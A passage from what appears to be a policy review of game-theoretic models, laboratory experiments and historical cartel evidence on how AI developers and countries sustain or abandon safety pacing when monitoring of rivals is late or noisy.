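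Two firms that start at the threshold can each race at top speed or pace, which means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1−g)(α−β). If only one races, its profit grows faster by (1−g)α, because its rival still paces. With a constant hazard λ, these two amounts are the cutoffs between the model's three regions.

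Below the lower cutoff, the danger is too small to outweigh the extra growth, and pacing can't last. Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, but each would race if it expected the other to race regardless, so pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is great enough that the leading firm gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. Racing in every situation is therefore no longer an equilibrium in the version without a lag.

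In this model, the hazard matters to firms only through the profits they would lose. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took society's losses into account. Legal liability for harm could have this effect, moving a race from the lowest region into the middle one.

In the version with a lag, a firm's new capabilities begin to earn profits, create risk and become visible to its rival only when it deploys them, L time units after developing them. The firms follow a trigger strategy in which they pace until one sees that the other has broken away, and then race forever. The information they act on is late but always correct. A firm that breaks away races undetected for L time units, and by the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead of (1−g)L that the rival cannot close. According to Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4, pacing survives in the middle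 region only if L is no greater than a limit, L*.

The limit can be calculated for α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. Per unit of current profit, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 and racing from the start is worth 1/(2+λ). Breaking away from a rival that keeps pacing until it finds out is worth

B(L) = 1/(1.5+λ) − e^(−(1.5+λ)L) × [1/(1.5+λ) − 1/(2+λ)].

When L is zero, this equals the value of ordinary racing, and it rises as L grows. Setting it equal to 0.4 gives the longest lag at which breaking away brings no gain.

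| Hazard λ | Value of racing together | Longest lag that allows pacing, L* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 and above | 0.333 or less | No limit |

At a hazard of 0.6, pacing is worth only 4 per cent more than racing, so even a small secret lead makes breaking away attractive. At 0.8, pacing is worth 12 per cent more, and the firms can tolerate a lag four times as long. At 1.0 and above, a firm would keep pacing even if its rival never found out, because the danger it created by racing would hurt it more than the lead would help.

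The model's time units have no fixed meaning, but the discount rate can be used to convert them to years. If firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, one unit is ten years, and the limits are about ten and a half months at a hazard of 0.6 and three and a half years at 0.8. But profits then grow by only 10 per cent a year when both firms race, which is slow for this industry. If every rate in the model were three times as high, the limits would be a third as long.

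In this version, both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every lag and every level of risk. If B will race regardless, A cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the more capable firm. Short lags and high stakes make pacing possible, but each firm must still expect the other to pace.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. In their model, this disclosure shortens or removes the lag, so pacing becomes sustainable under more conditions. They suggest embedding a third-party evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, in a company to track its internal research. Some developers have since promised to admit such evaluators.

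The remark also supports OpenAI's decision to include systems still in development in its competitor-conditional clause, since a response that waits for release comes late. However, the model assumes that a firm knows its rival's earlier progress exactly. An evaluator inside a company can misjudge whether monitoring covers enough training runs or whether an AI model is dangerous. Sending the evaluator's judgement to rivals immediately would shorten the lag but also pass on any mistakes.

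### The price of monitoring a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much monitoring an agreement needs and whether the parties would pay for it. The model has two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI development while continuing safety research. One is ahead in capability, and the other can catch up by secretly resuming development.

Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly advances and the other does not respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Monitoring produces findings at a chosen rate. The response window is the time before the secret programme overtakes the frozen leader. If a country discovers the other's advance within that window, it restarts its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0.

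A country gains 2.2 over racing if it cheats successfully, and 1.5 if it keeps the agreement. It therefore complies if a secret advance has at most a 68 per cent chance (1.5/2.2) of escaping detection, so a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it. Monitoring can be far from perfect, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues, although at that detection rate a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times out of three.

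The cost of monitoring depends on how long the country behind would need to catch up in secret. At the start of the pause this window is 12 months, so a 32 per cent chance of detection requires 0.032 findings a month. At Gan's assumed price, this costs each country 0.86 of its 1.5 gain from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme launched later catches up faster. The window shrinks to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed, and monitoring has to become more intensive to maintain the same chance of detection.

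At month 18.9, the window reaches 6.9 months and monitoring uses up the entire gain from cooperating. From then on, the countries would no longer agree to pay for it. If monitoring cost half as much, they would keep paying until month 31.8. Gan's game no longer applies after that, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

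Gan presents these dates as illustrations, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. They depend on national payoffs and a monitoring price that he chose without empirical evidence. The limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.9 if restarting is delayed by two months, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. When Gan replaces the assumed catastrophe risks with the much higher ones from his own simulation, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leading country would tolerate cheating rather than restart, so its threat to restart would not be credible.

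The main lesson for safety clauses is that a fixed standard of evidence may become unsuitable over time. Requiring three months of investigation before responding could be reasonable while rivals need a year to exploit a lapse, but not once they need only four months. Gan also finds that monitoring matters more between near equals. A country that matches the leader's computing power but is still six months behind in capability catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Leading AI developers are often closer to each other than the two countries in his main example.

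His calculation assumes that countries can openly share the cost of monitoring. Developers that write their policies separately have no joint budget for it, and each may prefer to rely on tests that another developer pays for.

### When knowing more about a rival adds to the danger

Better information helps in the models above, except when trust is low. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. The danger increases as the teams know more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

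In a simple version of their game, two teams each have a skill level between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the higher value of skill minus s wins. A disaster then occurs with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A team gains only if it wins and no disaster follows.

If neither team knows its own or its rival's skill, both choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. At that level, being slightly safer would reduce a team's chance of winning by enough to cancel the benefit of the lower risk. If both skills are public, the stronger team has to be careless enough to beat a rival that might abandon safety altogether, so its safety level can be no higher than its lead. The average lead is one third, which raises the average risk to 67 per cent.

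The average combines very different risks from close and uneven races. A team that knows it leads by 0.8 can choose s = 0.8 and reduce the risk to 20 per cent, whereas a team that leads by 0.1 creates a risk of 90 per cent. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) that public information can make a race safer or more dangerous, because competitors that discover a wide gap may compete less, while those that discover they are close may cut corners.

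These findings are compatible with those of Fudenberg and Koh because the models differ in two respects. First, as Fudenberg and Koh note, the race in *Racing to the Precipice* is static. The teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so information cannot deter anyone. Second, the teams learn about capabilities, while the firms in the models of stopping and pacing learn whether a rival has kept to a course of action.

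This difference matters for the published policies that excuse a developer from pausing when it lacks a significant lead. Under such a policy, accurate news that the race is close could prompt a developer to continue, even if both developers had excellent safeguards. Sharing information about safeguards separately from information about capabilities could avoid some of this danger, but it may be difficult in practice. A system card usually contains both, and a reader cannot judge whether safeguards are adequate without knowing what the model can do.

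### Developers that copy one another

The Anh Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common in a population. The basic game appears in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020). Two developers race for a prize that takes a number of rounds to win. In each round, each developer plays either SAFE or UNSAFE, where UNSAFE means skipping precautions to move faster. Two developers that always play SAFE finish together and split the prize. If only one always plays SAFE, the unsafe developer finishes first and takes the whole prize.

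Later versions include players that react to their rival. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes a conditional strategy in which a player plays safe only if the others did so in the past. This is the closest these models come to a competitor-conditional clause, although the strategy requires a response that a clause would only permit.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the payoffs for one such game. In each round, both players earn 1 if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe, so mutual unsafe play is better for both in a single round, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. The players still face a dilemma because one that has been unsafe may suffer a setback at the end and lose everything. Two players that are always safe can expect a total of 59 each, including half of the prize. Two that are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied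 by the chance of avoiding the setback, so mutual safety is better for both once the risk of a setback exceeds about 13 per cent.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reconstructs the evolutionary model behind this game using four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Which strategy is most common depends on the maximum risk of a setback.

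| Maximum setback risk | Most common strategy | Play when it meets itself | Expected total for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always unsafe | Unsafe in every round | 61 |
| 60% | Start unsafe, then copy | Unsafe in every round | 27 |
| 90% | Start safe, then copy | Safe in every round | 59 |

The middle row shows how conditional players can trap each other. At a risk of 60 per cent, two players that start unsafely and then copy each other remain unsafe throughout, although each player's expected payoff would more than double if both were safe. Neither has misread the other, but neither is willing to make the first safe move. The same would happen to two developers in a relaxation phase if each waited for the other to restore its safeguards.

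At a risk of 90 per cent, the players that start safely and then copy each other avoid this problem as long as they see each other's moves correctly. But this strategy is tit-for-tat, which a single misreading can disrupt. The totals imply a race of nine rounds on average, so two players make a total of 16 readings of each other before the last round. If each reading had a 5 per cent chance of being a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 56 per cent. The result that high private risk favours conditional safety therefore depends on developers reading each other's moves without error, which they cannot do.

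The risk in this game is also private, in that a developer that takes the fast route endangers only its own prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster ends both firms' profits. Neither this game nor those models include harm to the public.

### Late news and false news

None of these models includes a false signal that a compliant rival has cheated. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns late, but conclusively, that its rival has stopped, so it may keep racing in the meantime. This resembles a false alarm, except that the news eventually corrects the mistake. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm sees its rival's exact capability after a delay, so two firms that keep to the agreed pace never see a reason to race.

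In Gan's model, which comes closer to the problem, monitoring can miss a secret advance but never produces a false finding. He lists false findings and private monitoring among the complications he left out, and expects they could make cooperation harder.

Gan's payoffs can be used to estimate how much harder false findings make it to sustain an agreement. If each review has a 10 per cent chance of a false finding that sends two compliant countries back to racing, cooperation is worth 2.35 instead of 2.5 before monitoring costs. This makes cheating relatively more attractive and leaves less to spend on preventing it. The shortest response window at which the agreement works rises from 6.9 to 9.8 months, and the agreement fails before month 8 instead of at month 18.9. With a 20 per cent chance, the required window is 13.6 months, longer than the 12 months available at the start, so the agreement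 could never begin.

That calculation assumes that the countries, like Green and Porter's firms, respond to every finding even when both are known to comply. This assumption is unnecessary in models where news arrives late but is accurate.

The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* threaten to race forever if one of them breaks away, so a single false report of a breakaway could start a permanent race. If false reports arrived with a constant chance of 5 per cent a year and the firms reacted to each one, the race would more likely than not begin within 14 years, even with a shorter lag.

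There seems to be no formal model of an AI race with false alarms, although the literature is young and one may exist. The prediction that one misreading can set off a cascade of relaxed safeguards therefore comes from the theory of cartels and the noisy prisoner's dilemma. Its logic does not depend on what the players produce, but nobody appears to have worked it out for a race with a winner, a shared disaster and capabilities that change every few months. Some of these features could make a cascade less likely. For example, a developer that fears a disaster as much as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's highest region would keep pacing even after seeing its rival race, so a false alarm would not change its behavior.

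Late news and false news also call for different remedies. When news is late but true, developers should generally report sooner, though low trust may change this. When news may be false, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's result applies, and patient players can do better by collecting several results before anyone reacts. An embedded evaluator would face both problems, because it has to decide how long to check a suspected lapse before telling the developer's rivals.

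## Laboratory experiments on cooperation with unreliable signals

Economists have paid people to play repeated games in which signals are sometimes wrong. Because the experimenters create the errors, they know whether a player who retaliated was responding to a real lapse or to noise, which outsiders rarely know about companies. In most of these games, a fixed probability of another round serves as the discount factor.

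### How much noise cooperation survives

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, ran an experiment close to Green and Porter's model. They paired 240 Ohio State University students, who each chose high or low output in every round. Each player earned 25 points if both restricted output and 16 if neither did. If only one restricted output, that player earned 15 and the other 28. On the scale used for the two developers, g is 1/3 and ℓ is 1/9. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.9.

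After each round, both players saw the same number, which resembled a market price. It averaged 20 if both had restricted output, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. The number included a random error, whose typical size differed between groups. In the table, a payoff of 1 means constant cooperation and 0 means no cooperation.

| Standard deviation of the error | Best symmetric equilibrium in theory | Average payoff achieved |
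|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal at all | 0 | 0.27 |

The theoretical value in the fourth row is zero because no punishment can deter cheating when the signal is this noisy. Under the condition derived for relaxation phases, a lapse must make a bad signal more than 1+g times as likely. Here 1+g is 1.33, but a lapse makes a low number at most 1.22 times as likely. Players who kept the same partner still earned 0.47, but this was not significantly more than the 0.42 earned by a control group who met a different partner in every round.

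Cooperation declined gradually as noise increased, whereas in theory it collapses at a certain noise level. With an error of 5.7, players did better than the best symmetric equilibrium. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that players' mistakes may explain this. The best equilibrium in a noisy game involves a lot of defection, so players are more likely to cooperate by mistake. When signals are accurate, mistakes mostly reduce cooperation.

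Players needed time to learn how far they could trust the signal. Payoffs were almost the same in all groups at first but differed substantially by the third game. Games lasted ten rounds on average, so the difference took about 20 rounds to emerge. Developers that make four major releases a year would need five years to gain as much experience.

The strategy that best fitted most groups was to cooperate if the latest number was above a cutoff and otherwise defect. Players resumed cooperating as soon as the number recovered, rather than starting price wars of a fixed length. They also paid less attention to unreliable numbers. For a typical player who opened every game by cooperating, the estimates imply that a drop in the number from 20 to 15 cut the chance of cooperating from 90 to 46 per cent when the error was 1.4, but only from 73 to 63 per cent when it was 5.7. Reacting less to unreliable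 numbers prevents some needless punishment, but it also weakens deterrence.

### Waiting for a second bad signal

In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, players saw only whether their partner had cooperated or defected, whereas a price can be slightly low or very low. The 384 participants played in a laboratory at Harvard, and each game continued with a probability of 7/8 after each round. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the group. This made g, the cost of cooperating divided by each player's net gain when both cooperate, 2, 1, 0.67 or 0.33. In the main groups, the computer reversed one move in eight.

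Both players saw the move that was actually made, but only the player whose move had been reversed knew it was an accident. The errors are therefore more like a misuse filter that fails by accident, with its developer aware of the failure, than a false alarm about a filter that works. Errors were also common. If two players always tried to cooperate, about 88 per cent of eight-round games would still include at least one accidental defection.

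The table shows how players behaved in the last four games of each session. The earnings are the expected totals per game for three strategies, given how the other participants played.

| | g = 2 | g = 1 | g = 0.67 | g = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation in all rounds** | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| **Cooperation straight after a partner's first defection** | 17% or 29% | 63% | 67% | 66% |
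| **Return to cooperation after punishing** | 15% | 18% | 33% | 32% |
| **Earnings: defect for good after one bad round** | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| **Earnings: defect for good after three bad rounds in a row** | 1.8 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 29.2 |
| **Earnings: always defect** | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |

When g was 2, constant defection was the only equilibrium. The paper gives two figures for leniency in that group, both far below the rates in the other three groups. In those three, cooperation could be sustained, and about two thirds of players let a first defection pass.

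Noise made players more lenient. With g at 0.33, they overlooked a first defection 42 per cent of the time when there were no errors and 77 per cent of the time when one move in 16 was reversed. Overall cooperation was 78 per cent without errors and 82 per cent at that error rate, which is not a significant difference, so leniency seems to have offset the errors. It was not enough to offset the higher error rate, at which cooperation fell to 59 per cent.

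Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated how many participants used each of 20 strategies. In the three groups where cooperation was sustainable, about 60 per cent used lenient strategies, most of which waited for two or three bad rounds before punishing. When g was 2, 18 per cent used lenient strategies. Nobody appeared to use Pavlov, although it was an equilibrium when g was 0.33.

When the temptation to defect was moderate (g = 0.33), players who waited for three bad rounds before giving up on a partner earned 22 per cent more than those who gave up after the first. When the temptation was high (g = 2), they earned 41 per cent less. A developer deciding how much proof it needs that a rival has relaxed its safeguards would therefore have to consider the commercial gain from relaxing safeguards as well as the quality of its evidence.

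Under the theory of generosity, players should ignore bad signals at random, because a rival can exploit a fixed rule. Most of the participants' leniency instead relied on counting bad signals over several rounds. This left them open to partners who defected once at the start and then played leniently themselves. Such partners would have earned slightly more than anyone else in some groups, but hardly anyone tried this strategy. Companies that pay people to study their rivals may be more likely to try it.

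Participants seem to have been lenient for practical reasons. Many explained afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. Those who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task were no more likely to overlook a defection. Between 14 and 29 per cent of participants in each main group always defected, even in groups where this earned much less than cooperating. They almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more. A developer that wrongly expects its rivals to relax their safeguards could fail to discover its mistake for the same reason.

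Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study by Fudenberg and colleagues in 2016, finding a significant effect in the same direction as the original.

Wu and Axelrod's *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), which favoured contrition among players adapted to noise, reports a tournament between computer programs. Such a tournament can show which rules score well against a given set of opponents, but not which rules people choose. The 20 strategies in the Harvard study did not include a contrite one, so it remains unclear whether participants accepted punishment for moves they knew the computer had reversed.

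### When players see different signals

Aoyagi and colleagues tested something closer to misreading a rival. Their computer left each move unchanged but reported it incorrectly one time in ten. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.9, and g equalled ℓ. The first group saw every move correctly. In the second, both players saw the reports about both moves, so each player knew when the partner had received a wrong report. In the third, players saw only the report about their partner's move. The average payoff from each combination of moves was the same in all three groups.

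Participants in the private group cooperated about as often as those in the other two groups. Partners chose the same move slightly less often than in those groups, but still much more often than if they had chosen independently. Their success is surprising because, in theory, cooperation under private monitoring requires players to randomize their responses in very complicated ways.

The groups reached similar levels of cooperation in different ways. The most common cooperative strategies were all lenient under public and private monitoring, but none were under perfect monitoring. In the 2019 published version, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that these changes in strategy reduced the efficiency lost to noise.

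The leniency in the private group fits the reasoning described at the start, that a player who trusts its partner does better to ignore a single bad signal the partner doesn't know about. But players in this group were less forgiving than those who shared their signals, returning to cooperation more slowly once they had started punishing. If developers behave the same way, private information could make relaxation phases last longer without necessarily causing more of them. A published assessment might therefore be most valuable after a phase has begun, when each developer needs to know whether the other is ready to end it.

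Another laboratory study of private monitoring, by Matsushima and Toyama (2013), compared signals that were right 90 per cent of the time with signals that were right 60 per cent. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, participants cooperated more with the better signals and also reacted to them more strongly. A simple equilibrium model predicts a weaker reaction to the better signals, because a mild response to an accurate signal is enough to deter cheating. Better evaluations could therefore reduce false alarms but provoke a harsher reaction to those that remain.

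There is also some evidence on larger groups, where one defection can set off others. Duffy and Ochs (2009) put participants in groups of 6 or 14 and gave them a new partner from the group in each round. Players saw what their own partners did but not what happened in other pairs. In theory, they could have sustained cooperation by defecting against everyone after a single bad experience, because any defection would then eventually spread to the whole group. But cooperation broke down in these groups, while it held up between fixed partners. Later experiments by Camera and Casari found that cooperation survives only in very small groups.

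This is the closest laboratory evidence for a cascade, but the analogy is loose because the participants could not identify who had defected, whereas developers know whose model they are judging. Competitor-conditional clauses, however, depend little on whose model it is.

### Delayed, corrected and accumulated news

A few experiments bear on the remedies suggested by theory. Cason and Khan (1999) had groups contribute to a common fund and told some groups about past contributions only after a delay. Aoyagi and Fréchette report that these groups' contributions did not differ significantly from those of groups told immediately. This suggests that some delay is tolerable if the information is accurate. However, the experiment did not use a random ending, which can affect how people play.

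In an experiment by Feinberg and Snyder (2002), players had to infer what their partner had done from their own payoffs, which the experimenters occasionally altered. Players cooperated less when they were not told afterwards which payoffs had been altered. Correcting false alarms therefore seems to help even after players have seen them. A wrongly suspected developer would have reason to publish evidence in its defence, and its rivals would have reason to read it before deciding how long to keep their safeguards relaxed.

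In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo varied how long two competing firms had to wait before changing their output. They found that the advantage of responding quickly disappears when firms see only a noisy price. This result is consistent with the theoretical case for reviewing several releases together before reacting.

### Reacting to the rival or to one's own position

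The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) used the AI-race game described in the previous section. Participants played companies competing for technological supremacy. A safe move advanced a company by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5. After five rounds, the game continued with a probability of 0.8. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, compared with the 0.6 to 2.4 points earned per round. As in the model, unsafe moves exposed a winner to a setback that wiped out its earnings, with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

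The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338 of them, of whom 44 per cent were from South Africa and 11 per cent from Poland. Each player saw the other's last move, earnings, setback risk and position without error. False alarms were impossible, so the experiment can show how people respond to a rival's unsafe conduct but not to a mistaken report of it.

The researchers planned to test whether participants would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and whether a taste for gambling predicted unsafe play. They found neither effect. After the first round, players made unsafe moves 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels and 64 per cent of the time at a risk of 10 per cent. The findings about rivals come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after these null results.

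In the main exploratory analysis, the rival's last move was the strongest predictor of an unsafe choice. If a player who has just been safe and is level with the rival would be unsafe half the time after a safe move by the rival, an unsafe move by the rival raises that figure to about 65 per cent. In the analysis specified in advance, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout, the figure rises only to about 57 per cent, and the effect just misses the usual standard of significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

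The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is less consistent. If both players had just been safe, the one behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this effect was significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first moves. If both had just been unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that the player ahead was more likely to stay unsafe. Overall, the rival's conduct predicted unsafe choices better than whether the player was ahead or behind, but neither explained much of the variation.

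This difference matters for clauses triggered by rivals. Suppose A relaxes its safeguards after B's successful release. If A did so because it believes B relaxed its own, reliable evidence that B kept them could persuade A to restore its safeguards. But if A is instead responding to lost market share, that evidence would not persuade it, and any appeal to B's conduct would be a pretext. Better monitoring would then expose the pretext but not relieve the competitive pressure. A rule that depends on a developer's lead would at least state the real reason, but it would also permit relaxation when every rival had kept its safeguards.

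A player whose rival has just made an unsafe move may copy it to punish the rival or to avoid losing the prize. The game cannot fully separate these motives because each unsafe move also gains half a step on a safe rival. An experimenter could separate them by sometimes reporting a safe move as unsafe while showing both positions correctly. If players still made more unsafe moves, they would be responding to the rival's supposed conduct. None of the experiments above did this in a race.

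### From students to companies

Across these experiments, people often waited for a second bad signal before retaliating when they saw separate reports of each move, knew that errors were common and had a moderate temptation to defect. They were more patient than the firms in Green and Porter's model, which start a price war whenever the price falls below the trigger. This finding supports a clause that requires strong evidence, if a developer's staff would judge as cautiously as the participants did.

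That is uncertain because the instructions in the noisy games gave participants the exact payoffs and the rate at which signals would be wrong, and neither changed during a session. A developer has to estimate both. If it believes its tests of a rival's model are wrong one time in a hundred when they are wrong one time in eight, it will see little reason to wait for more evidence.

The stakes were also small. Participants at Harvard earned $22 on average for about 90 minutes, and those in the AI race experiment received £2 plus a bonus of at most £5. With billions of dollars at risk, a developer might examine the evidence more carefully, but would also have a stronger motive to interpret it in its own favour.

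Participants at Harvard took 1.3 seconds on average to choose a move. A safety committee, lawyers and a board would take much longer and could ask the rival for an explanation, so companies might be even slower to react than the participants were. But a committee that has formally found a rival unsafe may be reluctant to reverse its decision, whereas a participant could return to cooperation in the next round without explaining why.

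No one outside these games was at risk. When players restricted output or exchanged points, defection reduced only the players' own earnings. In the AI race game, an unsafe winner could lose only their own money. If strangers could be hurt, some people might be more reluctant to relax safeguards, and some might react more harshly to a rival they believed was endangering the public. These experiments did not test either possibility.

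## Evidence on price wars from real cartels

Economists who study real cartels have to infer which bad signals were noise from prices, shipments and occasionally a member's private notes, whereas experimenters know because they create the noise themselves. The evidence from real cartels confirms that they fall into price wars and recover from them, as in Green and Porter's model. It is less clear that misreadings caused the wars, and some of the best-documented cartels tried hard to find out what had happened before retaliating.

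### A railway cartel with two kinds of prices

The classic case is the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. It operated openly, since cartels were legal in the United States until 1887. According to a lecture at MIT by Ellison (2022), the railways hired a consultant, Albert Fink, to run it. Fink announced an official rate every week and had people count the grain cars leaving Chicago, so each railway knew how much the others carried but not whether they had secretly given shippers a discount. In Green and Porter's market, firms instead see the price and have to guess the output. The railways still faced the same uncertainty, because heavy traffic on one line could mean a secret discount or just more grain bound for that port.

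Robert Porter tested the model on this cartel in 1983, using 328 weekly observations. To separate changes in the railways' conduct from changes in demand, he used the winter closure of shipping on the Great Lakes. Ships carried grain more cheaply than trains but could not sail when the straits froze, so demand for rail transport rose for reasons unrelated to the cartel. He classified the weeks as cooperation or price war twice, once from reports in a railway newspaper and once by using a statistical model to infer the state of the cartel from prices and shipments.

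After allowing for other influences, rates were about 46 per cent higher in cooperative weeks than in price wars by the newspaper's classification, and about 72 per cent higher by the inferred classification. Price wars took up about 28 per cent of all weeks. The average rate was 28 cents per hundred pounds during cooperation and 16 cents during wars. At the start of one war, the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in a single week, far too quickly for a change in costs to explain it.

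Porter's results rule out a cartel that behaved the same way throughout, but they do not show what started the price wars. A cartel that collapsed because of real cheating and later re-formed, as Stigler would have expected, would also have had some weeks of collusion and some weeks of price war.

### What set off the railway wars

Ellison (1994) re-examined the same cartel to see whether wars followed suspicious events. He let the chance of a war depend on whether one was already under way and on unusual patterns in the traffic. The estimates he gave in his lecture put the weekly chance of a cooperating cartel entering a war at about 3 per cent, and of a cartel at war returning to cooperation at about 7 per cent. This implies that wars lasted about 14 weeks on average, separated by about 38 weeks of cooperation. A trigger strategy would produce long, continuous wars like these.

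Price wars were more likely to start after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after total traffic had been unexpectedly heavy. Either could have resulted from a secret discount. However, these effects were only marginally significant and too weak to deter cheating. A railway that cheated could have gained about 10 per cent in market share while raising the chance of a war by only a few percentage points.

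Ellison suggests two explanations. Fink may have punished too slowly, giving the railways good reason to cheat. Or Fink may have used a better signal than economists can reconstruct, which would make his reactions look weaker than they were. The data include only 8 to 11 wars, too few to settle the question.

Ellison also looked for cheating directly by testing whether demand was suspiciously high in some weeks. He found suggestive evidence that it was, so some of the railways' suspicions were probably correct. The price data cannot confirm this because they record the rate that Fink told the railways to charge, which may differ from what shippers paid.

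Ellison concluded that his estimates gave some support to Green and Porter's theory. The estimates support the claim that suspicion helped start the wars, but nobody can be sure that the suspected railways were innocent, so the wars may not have been false alarms.

### Breaking ranks without a misreading

Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, offered the main rival explanation, which they published as an article in 1986. In their model, every firm sees the current level of demand before it sets its price, and nobody misreads anything. Suppose N firms share the monopoly profit and each earns Π. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost NΠ, so it gains (N−1)Π. It then loses the future profits from cooperation, which are worth K today. The monopoly price can therefore last only if

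(N−1)Π ≤ K.

In a boom, Π rises but K does not, because K depends on average future demand. When demand is high enough, the firms have to lower their price until undercutting it is no longer profitable. Prices fall although nobody has cheated, and the firms never have to carry out a punishment.

Safeguards could fail in the same way if the two developers with δ = 0.9 faced a gain from relaxing alone, g, that was 0.5 in most rounds but 10 in a random one in ten. Both developers know the value of g before they act. Future cooperation is worth at most 9 today, so no threat can stop a developer from relaxing when g is 10. Both relax in those rounds and keep their safeguards in all others. Safeguards are therefore relaxed 10 per cent of the time, even though every signal is accurate. In the earlier example, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent produced almost the same share, 9 per cent, so an outsider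 who knew only how often developers relaxed could not tell whether false alarms or occasional large gains were the cause.

Better evaluations reduce false alarms but not the temptation to relax safeguards. That temptation falls only if relaxing them becomes less profitable or future cooperation becomes more valuable.

Rotemberg and Saloner argued that the railway price wars of the 1880s and a price war among carmakers in the 1950s occurred when demand was high. They also found that cement prices tended to fall in booms and rise in recessions, although the cement industry was a standard example of cartels breaking up in recessions.

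### How to tell misreading from temptation

The railway price wars followed heavy traffic, which fits both the theory that temptation causes wars and the theory that suspicion does. Heavy traffic makes a discount more profitable, and it also looks like the result of one. The theories make different predictions only when temptation and suspicion do not occur together.

| | Misreading | Temptation |
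|---|---|---|
| **Before the breakdown** | An unexpected bad signal, even if breaking ranks would bring only the usual gain | An unusually large gain from breaking ranks, even if all signals are good |
| **Duration** | As long as the punishment lasts, even if the gain falls | Until the gain falls |
| **Effect of proof that the rival complied** | Can end the breakdown early | None |

Later researchers tried to separate surprises in the grain market from changes that the railways could foresee. *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2009) added commodity market shocks and transport rates outside the cartel to Porter's analysis. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) used spot and futures prices in Chicago and New York to estimate what traders expected and how wrong they were. If price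 wars mostly followed surprises rather than foreseeable swings in demand, this would favour misreading as the explanation, though not conclusively. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, a boom can also come as a surprise if the firms notice it before they set prices.

Some evidence supports temptation as a cause of price wars. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found that the number of weeks left until the lakes reopened helped explain rate cuts in winter. The railways knew that ships would soon take part of their business, so they had less future profit to protect (a shrinking K in the notation above). Unexpected demand shocks and the entry of new firms also mattered. *The JEC Revisited* adds debt as a possible cause, noting that a cartel of express companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period. The two industries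 may have differed in other ways, but the reasoning is plausible, since a firm with large debts may be unable to wait for the rewards of cooperation.

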